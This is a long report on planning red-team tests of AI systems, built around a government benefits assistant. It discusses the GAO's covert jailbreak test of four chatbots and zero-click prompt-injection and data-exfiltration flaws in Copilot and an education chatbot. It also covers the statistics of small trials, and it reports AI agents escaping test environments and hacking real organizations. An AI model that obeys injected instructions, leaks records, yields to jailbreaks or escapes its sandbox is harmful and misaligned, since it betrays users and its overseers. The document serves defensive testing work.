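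The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-team exercise that found 139 new ways to get past safeguards. The report was never published, reportedly for political reasons. An agency doesn't have to publish its weaknesses, but it should settle before the test who will receive the results, so that nobody can withhold them from the authorizing official after seeing how bad they are.

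The other exercise took place in Singapore and online in late 2024, when the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority recruited people to look for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results helped build new benchmarks. Because these researchers helped organize the exercises they describe, their view that other governments should copy this approach isn't independent. Their case for recruiting widely is still persuasive, because English-speaking engineers are unlikely to notice an insult in Thai.

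### Settling the scope

TAIRC, a research centre, recommends that an agency start by identifying the decision the exercise will inform and who will make it. Otherwise the exercise may produce an alarming report that nobody has to act on. TAIRC borrows the idea of "rules of engagement" from a 2008 NIST guide to security testing. These are the detailed permissions and limits that everyone agrees on before a test, and the people accountable for the test sign them.

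For the benefits assistant, the decision might be whether caseworkers at one office may use it with the record lookup switched on. Depending on the results, the official could allow the drafting but withhold the lookup. The table gives a possible scope.

| Choice | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether one office may use the assistant with record lookup |
| System version | A dated model version, with the system prompt, tools and settings planned for launch |
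| Boundary | Everything from the arrival of a letter to the moment an email leaves the mail software |
| Access and knowledge | Design documents, system prompt and tool logs, but no power to change the code |
| Attacker roles | Claimant, careless employee and malicious caseworker |
| Team | Two security testers, an experienced caseworker, and a benefits adviser who speaks Somali |
| Independence | Nobody who helped build the assistant, and a separate scorer |
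| Time limit | Ten working days of exploration, followed by 60 fixed trials |
| Success criteria | Another claimant's record in a draft, or an email sent without approval |
| Severity scale | Four levels, each defined by an event |
| Records | Full model input, tool calls, draft, mail log, version and time for every run |
| Stopping and reporting | Stop if real data or an outside connection appears, and report serious findings within a day |

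The version matters more than it would for ordinary software because a provider can change a rented model without any action by the agency. The agency should ask for a version that the provider promises to keep fixed, and log its identifier with each run. If the provider won't disclose a detail, such as a filter on incoming text, TAIRC advises recording that as a limitation.

Testers with full knowledge of the system find more in two weeks than testers who have to guess. But the agency may also want to know what a claimant could do without that knowledge. One of the security testers could spend the first three days writing letters before reading the design documents and joining the others. This has to come first because the tester can't forget the system prompt after reading it.

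The caseworker brings knowledge of the job that the security testers lack. A strange letter might fool the model but make any experienced member of staff suspicious, and the caseworker can help the others write one that looks like ordinary mail. The caseworker will also notice when a draft is subtly wrong. The Defense Department's pilot had plenty of this kind of expertise, since many of its participants were clinicians.

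Independent testing is harder to arrange. According to Lloyd's answer, the GOV.UK Chat team worked with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic both to set up safeguards and to test them. People who have built a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, though nothing suggests that either organization tested the chatbot leniently. Kennedy and colleagues similarly criticize in-house testing for favouring the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might describe.

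Outside testers, however, may know less about an agency's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls the Defense Department's pilots with private partners encouraging but "too ad hoc and narrow". It proposes that the department's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell red-team systems before deployment, because outside vendors don't know the military's missions and classified threats as well. But the department created the Cell to speed up the delivery of AI, so the Cell would have a reason to want good results. In the benefits agency, the caseworker can be on the agency's staff as long as the scorer doesn't report to the manager whose project is waiting for approval.

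Each level of the severity scale should describe an event, so that two people reading the same log will choose the same level. For this assistant, the most severe level could be another claimant's data leaving the agency. The second could be that data reaching a draft that a caseworker could still stop, and the third could be a lookup of the wrong record that never reaches the draft. Everything else would go in the lowest level. The official can decide separately which levels block authorization.

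A screenshot of a bad draft isn't enough of a record because it leaves out the earlier text, the settings and any failed attempts. The winner of the bias bounty learned to film each test and change one thing at a time, and thought the judges then handled the reports faster.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own aims. In September, NIST also released a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Both cover AI evaluation in general, so an agency scoping a red-team pilot would still have to choose which attackers and outcomes to consider.

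### Free exploration, then a frozen set

The exercise needs two phases because finding an attack and measuring how often it works are different jobs. In the first phase, testers explore and can try anything within the rules. They drop ideas that fail, reword ones that nearly work, and investigate anything odd. In the second phase, they choose a set of attacks, settle every detail in advance, and run each trial exactly as planned. Any success rate the agency reports should come from the second phase.

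Suppose a tester sends 40 differently worded letters on Monday and 2 succeed, a rate of 5%. On Tuesday the tester sends the better of those two another 20 times to see whether its success was a fluke, and it succeeds 14 times. If the agency combines the two days, it gets 16 successes in 60 attempts, or 27%. Another day with the same letter would probably raise the rate further without any change in the assistant, because the combined rate depends mostly on how the tester splits the attempts between new letters and repeats of one that worked.

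The measured success rate can also be too high if it includes the runs used to choose the attacks. An attack that testers keep because it worked on the first try may have succeeded partly by luck. Results for the frozen set must therefore come only from fresh runs. The exploratory findings still belong in the evaluation pack, described without a percentage, because a single record disclosed during exploration proves that disclosure is possible.

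The system must stay frozen during the trials, as well as the attacks. If a developer hears about a successful letter on Wednesday and adds a filter that evening, Thursday's trials test a different assistant. Developers should wait until the trials end to make repairs, unless something already in use has the same flaw. The scoring rule must also stay the same, unlike the rules of the bias bounty.

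The testers also need to set the number of trials before they start. Stopping at the first success produces a higher success rate than finishing the set, and testers who keep going after a disappointing result can usually find a better one. If the test software crashes before the model has read the letter, the team can repeat the run but should keep a record of the crash. If the assistant itself crashes after reading a hostile letter, the team should count the crash as a test result.

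A frozen set can't contain attacks the testers didn't think of, and it gets easier to pass as developers learn what is in it. After a repair, the team should rerun the whole set, because a change that blocks one attack may let another through. The team should also spend a few more days looking for new attacks, in case the developers have made the system handle the letters in the set without fixing the underlying weakness.

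### The benefits assistant's 60 trials

Four testers have 40 working days between them over two weeks. They use the first day to check the test environment and the last to prepare the frozen set. On the other days, they work through the coverage table, giving most of their time to letters and attachments.

While the others look for attacks, the caseworker writes ten new cases and withholds them from the team. Each has an invented claimant, a record and an ordinary letter, perhaps about a change of address or a missed payment. At the end of the fortnight, the team picks the most successful attack from each of six families and adds each one separately to all ten cases, for a total of 60 trials. Nobody has tried the attacks on these cases before, a precaution CAISI also took in its hijacking experiment.

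| Attack family | How the hostile text reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Visible text | A paragraph in an ordinary typed letter |
| Hidden text | Formatting or metadata in an attached file |
| Scanned letter | Print on paper that the agency scans |
| Other language | A typed letter in Somali |
| Old record | A free-text field that the claimant filled in months earlier |
| Saved note | An earlier letter, followed by an innocent one |

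Each trial in the last family needs two letters, and the scorer judges only what happens after the second. The ten cases should also be run once without an attack to check that the assistant is working normally. With the extra letters, the assistant processes 80 letters in total.

Using the same ten cases for every family makes the families easier to compare. If scanned letters succeed 4 times out of 10 and typed ones never do, the difference isn't due to easier cases. But one odd case can affect all six results, so the caseworker should make the cases as varied as the real post.

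The scorer checks each trial for two outcomes. The first is a draft containing any field from another claimant's record. The assistant may legitimately look up a partner's linked claims, so none of the ten claimants has a partner, and any other person's details in a draft count as a disclosure. The second is an email sent without approval. Nobody clicks the approval button during the trials, so any message in the mail log is a failure.

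Software can search the drafts for the invented names and amounts, but it could miss a payment written out in words or a detail translated into Somali. With only 60 drafts, a person should read them all. Before the trials, the team should put another claimant's details into a draft by hand and confirm that the search finds them, because a broken search would report no leaks even if there were some. The team should also send a message that bypasses the approval step and confirm that the log records it.

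In each hostile instruction, the testers ask for both outcomes. This is realistic, because a claimant who wants someone else's record gets nothing until the email goes out, but the extra demand might make the model more likely to refuse. During exploration, the testers should compare asking for both with asking only for the record. If asking for both works less well, they should ask only for the record in the trials and attack the approval step separately. They would still check the mail log every time.

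The team should report the two outcomes separately, each as a number out of ten for every family and out of 60 overall. The total is still 60 trials, even though each one is scored twice. Ten trials can't give a precise rate for a family, but they can show that an attack works often enough to need attention. If an attack succeeds once, the testers can repeat it as often as they like afterwards, as long as they report the repeats separately.

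This set doesn't test whether an attack changes the eligibility recommendation, which the coverage table marks for many tests, because that would need many more clean runs for comparison. It also leaves out the guidance library and caseworkers' typed requests, which the testers only explore. The evaluation pack should state these omissions next to the results, or the official may think the 60 trials covered the whole table.

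### Keeping the test away from real people and systems

The testers are trying to make the assistant disclose records and send emails, so the records should belong to invented people and the emails should not reach anyone. The invented records should be as long and messy as real ones, with old notes, spelling mistakes and half-finished forms. Changing the names on real records isn't safe enough, because a rare illness and a small town together may still identify someone.

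A dummy lookup tool should allow exactly what the real one allows, because a looser one will exaggerate the problem and a stricter one will hide it. The approval step has to be the real software, since the official would learn nothing from a dummy version about the button that caseworkers will use. After that step, a dummy mail server should record each message as sent without delivering it. The test addresses should not belong to anyone, in case the dummy server fails.

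If the agency rents its model, the test can't run with "no live connections" at all, because every letter has to go to the provider. The test network should allow that one connection and block the rest. If an attack then gets the assistant to write a draft that loads an image from an outside server, the image won't load, but the log will show the attempt.

The agency should enforce these limits with network controls, not instructions to the model. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened. Cybersecurity experts have said that the test environments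 lacked technical controls and outside monitoring.

OpenAI's models accessed the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in July. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that its test agents had acted against real people. The researchers had connected the agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

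The benefits assistant is much less likely to break into anything, because its developers haven't asked it to hack and it can't run code. But an ordinary configuration mistake could still connect the test to real people. For example, someone might copy the assistant's settings from the live system and forget to change the mail server address, so that the next successful attack would send a real email.

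In November, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on preventing such accidents, *Securing AI testing environments*. It is mainly for organizations that test AI for cybersecurity work, especially where a model can run code or use networks and credentials. It recommends working out how an agent could misuse its tools, limiting its permissions, and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A benefits agency can follow all of this cheaply, for instance by giving the assistant a test password that expires at the end of the fortnight.

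The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave similar advice in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They tell organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Their definition of a "control incident" also helps with the stopping rule. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, which the agencies count as instructed.

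The testers should expect hostile letters to cause some failures, and should carry on when they do. For example, a letter might ask for a neighbour's record and the assistant might put it in the draft. If the assistant tries to reach another database after the lookup fails, and no letter asked it to, the testers should stop and find out why. They should also stop if a real claimant's name appears anywhere, because the test environment must then be connected to something it shouldn't be.

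The rules should name the person who can stop the test and a deputy in case that person is unavailable. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, and the first day is a good time to do it. The team can start a harmless run, cut the assistant's access halfway through, and check the logs to see whether anything continued.

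## Covert tests and attacks on products in use

A test before launch uses invented records and a closed network. Once a product is in use, outsiders can attack the live system, with the supplier's filters, account checks and connections in place. Government auditors did this to four public chatbots in 2026, and security researchers have done it several times to office software.

### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

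In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks. All four eventually provided it, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November.

GAO chose these platforms because they were the four most used. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. It did not reveal which platform produced which result. The investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

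The commentator Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI. They started with prewritten prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, which failed on every platform. Then they improvised, basing each new message on the last answer. They had planned to end a test once a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any, but every platform produced some in under 12 working hours.

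If GAO's investigators had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they would have reported that all four chatbots resisted. CAISI's hijacking experiment found a similar gap between published attacks and new ones, but it used expert red-teamers, while GAO's investigators needed only what they call "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

The chatbots suggested specific targets and methods, and two gave an exact date and time. To check the plans, the investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the places. They found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO still judged that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information. It said none of the information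 was new, but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months".

The safeguards on every platform reacted at some point by refusing requests, removing content or suspending an account. But the one suspension that Brinsa describes came after the test had ended and the investigators had what they wanted. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

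### How the companies responded

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said they were still working on safety, Mascaro reports.

OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that 3 (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa, while GAO succeeded in all four of its own tests. Both results could be right, because a conversation can produce a dangerous plan even if nearly every reply looks acceptable by itself, though OpenAI and GAO may also have disagreed about what counts as dangerous. People testing an agency's chatbot should therefore judge whole conversations as well as single replies.

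The test had one run on each platform and used two different scenarios, so nobody can use the results to rank the chatbots, even if the companies' names leak. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO also could not safely verify every step of the plans. The companies have changed their models and safeguards since the spring, so the test doesn't show how today's versions would respond.

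The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) also drew on tests, in this case of a jailbreak strategy against three popular platforms. Its analysts judged, with moderate confidence, that safety measures are unlikely to improve significantly while the platforms remain fully useful for legitimate purposes.

### What a chatbot test tells an agency

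The GAO test is good evidence about jailbreaks. An agency that builds a public chatbot on one of these models should assume a patient user with no special training may get forbidden content out of it. The agency should also ask whether the provider watches for abuse of rented models as it does for customers of its own chat service.

The test provides very little evidence about the benefits assistant's main risks. GAO's investigators typed their requests into their own accounts. They didn't hide instructions in someone else's mail, and there were no claimants' records to steal. A model that refused all their requests might still copy one claimant's address into a letter to another, because looking up an address is an ordinary part of the job and no safety rule forbids it.

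### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails, files and chats its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

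The victim didn't have to click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. Instructions in the email then made the model send out private information through an image link, as in the attack on the benefits assistant's preview window.

Microsoft had defences against each part of the attack. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the researchers got past a filter for prompt injections and a step that removes outside links. Another rule blocked the page from contacting unknown websites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address. The Teams service would fetch an outside page on request, so Microsoft's own software delivered the stolen data. A tester who had checked the rule and the Teams service separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

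Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Neither score measures how likely an attack is.

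The flaw was fairly predictable. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, but the victim had to click a link to release the data. Willison (2025) had seen similar attacks in a dozen products and blames them on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. An official can look for all three in a system's design documents before anyone runs a test.

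### Copilot flaws in 2026

On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now working as Cato AI Labs, published three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents them as successors to the EchoLeak flaw. The attack again starts with an email the victim never has to open, which Copilot reads while handling a legitimate request.

One of the three attacks sends data out through an image address, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the area where the code runs, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. Faisal's *An Unread Email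 Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports their complaint that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that could leak sensitive data, is a closer parallel to the benefits assistant's saved notes. The security company Varonis disclosed the flaws in August. The attack used malicious web addresses and planted text in Copilot's persistent memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers.

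These flaws in a commercial product matter to governments because they buy the same kind of software. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, for example, has used Microsoft's Copilot. An agency that authorizes such an assistant has to consider outside email as a possible route for attacks, even if the assistant never deals with the public.

### A vendor's test of an education chatbot

One published case does involve a government office, which had deployed a chatbot to answer residents' questions about education. The security company SentinelOne describes testing it in *Breaking the Black Box*. The testers had no access to the chatbot's instructions or design. The chatbot kept no memory between messages and refused their direct commands, role-play and attempts in another language.

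The system did worse when the testers asked for output in a format meant for software. It produced a web button that linked to a made-up malicious site, and later disclosed what appeared to be its system prompt. This fits the MLCommons benchmark, in which requests wrapped in a structured format were among the most successful jailbreaks.

Outsiders can check very little of this. SentinelOne doesn't give a date, name the office or the model, or say how many attempts the testers made, so nobody can calculate a success rate or repeat the test. The company also sells protection for AI systems, which gives it a reason to publish a striking example. Without the other results, readers can't assess its claim that the chatbot did better than 80% of the bots it tests.

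SentinelOne's testers had never seen the original prompt, so they couldn't know that the leaked version was nearly word for word, as the company claims. Models sometimes invent plausible instructions. The chatbot's earlier behavior does give the claim some support. The leaked text included an instruction to treat questions about how the chatbot worked as if a child had asked them, and the chatbot had already answered such a question in a childish tone. The malicious button is a weaker finding, because it could hurt a resident only if other software displayed it. SentinelOne reports no harm to anyone. The case is one vendor's report of one system, so it is useful mainly as a source of ideas for tests.

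### What these cases add

Attacks on finished products reveal faults that are hard to see in a model or a component alone. EchoLeak depended on how Copilot's search, the page that displayed its answers and the Teams service worked together. A benchmark that gives a model hostile text and scores its reply would not cover the display page or Teams. The repeated discoveries of flaws in Copilot also show that a supplier can block one route for leaking data and leave others open, or create new ones when it adds features.

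Covert tests and attacks on products in use also give a better idea of the consequences. GAO's site visits revealed more about the danger of an answer than an automated judge could. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. This is evidence of real misuse, but the gunmen may not have had to get round any safeguards.

### Where incident reports mislead

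Researchers found most of the known prompt injection flaws in office products by looking for them. Copilot appears often in their reports, but that may be because it is widely used and many people study it. An assistant with no published flaws could be safer, or it could be that no one has tested it seriously.

The reports also rarely include the number of failed attempts. Researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's research tool, in which a hidden instruction in an email made the tool send private information to an outside website. They reported success in 100% of repeated tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. That figure measures the reliability of the finished attack and leaves out the versions that failed during development and the number of criminals who have tried anything similar.

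ShadowLeak also shows why "no known exploitation" is a weaker claim than "no exploitation". The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. A supplier can search its own logs and is in the best position to know, but it has an interest in reassuring customers. For EchoLeak and ReLeak, we can fairly conclude only that nobody has reported any victims.

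News coverage sometimes misreports a demonstration as a crime. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covers ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In June, Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026) covered another flaw that researchers had found. The headline of Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also suggests a leak, although the summary describes only a flaw that "could have enabled" theft. Anyone compiling incidents for an evaluation pack should read past the headline and record whether there was a victim.

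They should also record the cause. For example, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents reached Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data, but this incident should be grouped with accidents from badly isolated tests, not prompt injections.

### Which flaws testing could have caught

Testers could in principle have found weaknesses in all of these products before release by testing each whole system. The table shows what they would probably have had to do.

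| Case | Test that might have caught it | Why testers could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's four chatbots | Long conversations in which testers improvise after each refusal | Prewritten prompts all failed |
| EchoLeak | A hostile email, with a record of all outgoing traffic | The data left through a trusted Microsoft address |
| ReLeak | The same test for images, saved files and code | The documentation described a block on outgoing traffic |
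| CoSnitch | A malicious link, followed by a check of what the memory kept | A tester who looks only at the first answer sees half the attack |
| Education chatbot | Requests for code and other structured output | The chatbot refused ordinary hostile requests |

The education chatbot's flaws would have been the easiest to find, since the testers needed only the chat window. EchoLeak would have been much harder to find, because specialists had to defeat several defences in a row. A small team with two weeks might have failed to get past the first defence and reported that the product was safe.

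An easier way to look for this kind of flaw is to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and test separately what the assistant could then send out. For the benefits assistant, testers could put an image link into a draft by hand and see whether the preview loads it. They could also ask for the list of trusted addresses and check whether any of them will fetch an outside page. These tests require no skill at writing injections, and they might have exposed the Teams route.

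An agency that buys a finished product can run some of these tests with dummy accounts, but it can't fix the flaws it finds, and it may not hear about those that others have found. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for roughly four months before it finished fixing the flaw. An official who authorized Copilot in March 2025 would have accepted a risk that Microsoft knew about but the public didn't. Even without knowing about the flaw, the official could have closed that entry channel by keeping outside email away from the assistant.

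## What a small test can and cannot prove

Suppose that in the 60 trials of the benefits assistant, one draft contains another claimant's record and no email goes out without approval. Once the testers have checked the logs and ruled out a fault in their own set-up, the disclosed record proves that a hostile letter can get one person's data into another person's draft. They should try to reproduce it, but a few failed repeats don't refute it, because an attack may succeed only one time in fifty. The email result proves only that no unapproved email went out in those 60 trials.

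*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour as a type of "existence proof". It needs no statistics, but the official will need them to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

### The upper bound after no successes

Let *p* be the chance that one trial succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

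(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors are worried about, and warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

For 60 clean trials, the bound is 4.9%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is accurate enough above about 30 trials. For ten trials, it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

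The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But 60 trials can't distinguish zero from 2%, since an assistant that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 60 about 30% of the time. The usual formula for error bars gives an error of exactly zero when no attack succeeds, so it doesn't reflect this uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

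For the disclosed record, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one success as well as the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)^60 + 60*p*(1 − *p*)^59 = 0.05.

The solution is 7.7%. The testers observed a rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

Lowering the bound requires many more trials. Getting it below 5% takes 59 clean trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that getting it below 1% takes 299 and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that for very rare harms, assurance has to come from something other than more tests.

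Besides running trials, the agency can inspect the code behind the email approval button. If the inspection finds no way to bypass the button, the official has good reason to think the rate of unapproved emails is far below 4.9%. No such code controls what the model writes in a draft, so the official has to rely much more on the trials to estimate the rate of disclosures.

### The chance of success over many attempts

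An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a 4.9% success rate per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts will succeed about 71% of the time. So an assistant could pass all 60 trials even if a claimant could probably defeat it by sending 25 letters. The 71% is a worst case because it assumes the highest success rate consistent with the trials. But even a low rate matters in an office that receives many letters. At 0.1% per letter, a thousand hostile letters would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

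The formula also explains some impressive claims about jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the established method generated only one answer. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

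They then tried the simplest alternative, sending 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each, with a setting that makes the answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

### When trials resemble each other

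The 4.9% bound assumes 60 independent trials, but the team will run only six attacks, each in ten cases. If the assistant ignores white text in one attached file, it will probably ignore it in the next, so the second trial adds less information than the first.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*. At 0, one result in a family doesn't help predict the others, and at 1 all ten results are the same. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 60 trials provide as much information as about 11 independent ones. With 11 trials, the formula gives a bound of roughly 24%.

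Kaur calls this approximation a heuristic because the correction was designed to measure spread, not to bound rare events. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate and uses the correlation to set how widely those rates vary. The table gives both versions for 60 trials with no successes.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate bound | Beta-binomial bound |
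|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 39% |

The team can't use a clean run to choose a row, because if every attack fails, there are no differences between families from which to estimate the correlation. The team has to assume a value, perhaps after looking at how much the attacks varied during exploration, and should label it as an assumption in the evaluation pack.

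The table also does not account for the link between families that comes from testing them on the same ten cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in tests that include one question translated into many languages. More families and more cases would help with both problems. If the agency can run only 60 trials, testing 20 attacks in three cases each would usually give a tighter overall bound than testing six attacks in ten cases each, though the testers would learn less about each attack.

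### When some tasks are much harder than others

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times (0.43^25), and the average would have reached nearly 100%.

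Some attacks must therefore have kept failing however often CAISI repeated them. For example, if two of the five planted tasks always succeeded, two succeeded on 42% of attempts and one never succeeded, the average success rate would be 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25, close to what CAISI found.

Claude Opus 4.5's results have a similar pattern. The Decoder reported a success rate of 4.7% for a single attack, and the rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been identical and independent, it would have risen to 38% and 99%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success.

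Using an average rate in the formula overstates the danger from someone who keeps repeating a randomly chosen attack, but understates the danger from someone who finds the weak spot. In the benefits assistant's trials, only ten letters are scans. If none of the ten attacks succeeds, the bound for scanned letters alone is 26%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 25 scanned letters would succeed is more than 99.9%. An overall bound of 4.9% can hide this, so the team should also report a bound for each family.

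### Attackers are not a random sample

The testers cannot take a random sample of the hostile letters that people will write over the next three years, so they cannot generalize to all of them as a pollster generalizes from randomly chosen voters to the whole electorate. They chose the six most successful attacks they had found, which probably makes the measured rate higher than it would be for a typical hostile letter, but someone may later write a more successful attack. The bound applies only to these six attacks, in cases like these ten, against this version of the assistant.

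Running more trials of one kind of attack makes the measured success rate more precise, but it doesn't show how well other kinds work. AI4I (2026), a research institute in Turin, made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several leading models with fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play. The confirmed success rate was 0.2% or lower. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a different method, in which an attacking model rewrote its prompt after each refusal and usually succeeded within two rewrites.

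A bound also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reported 200 failed coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attacks were independent, they would give an upper bound of 1.5%, far below the 17.8% success rate of single attempts in the screen test.

Skilled testers who explore freely try a wider range of attacks than a fixed set contains, but their attempts are hard to count. Testers who send a hundred letters, each based on the reply to the last, have not run a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because repeating it would mean starting again with different people who knew nothing of the first attempt. A fortnight in which four testers found nothing is therefore one trial with no successful attacks. For one such trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on how often such teams would succeed, which is almost no limit.

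The fortnight still has value, which depends on how likely the team would have been to find a weakness if there was one. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

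An agency can get some idea of its testers' skill by first giving them a version of the assistant with a known weakness. If they miss the weakness, their failure to break the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

### NIST's advice on generalizing

NIST's risk profile for generative AI (AI 600-1) advises organizations to avoid extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". It says jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. It also suggests listing the risks that nobody could measure and explaining why. For the benefits assistant, that list would include attacks through the guidance library.

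According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), announced in February 2026, evaluators often confuse a model's performance on a fixed set of questions with its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running each question more times gives a better measure of performance on the fixed set, but performance on the wider population is more uncertain because the evaluators could have picked other questions.

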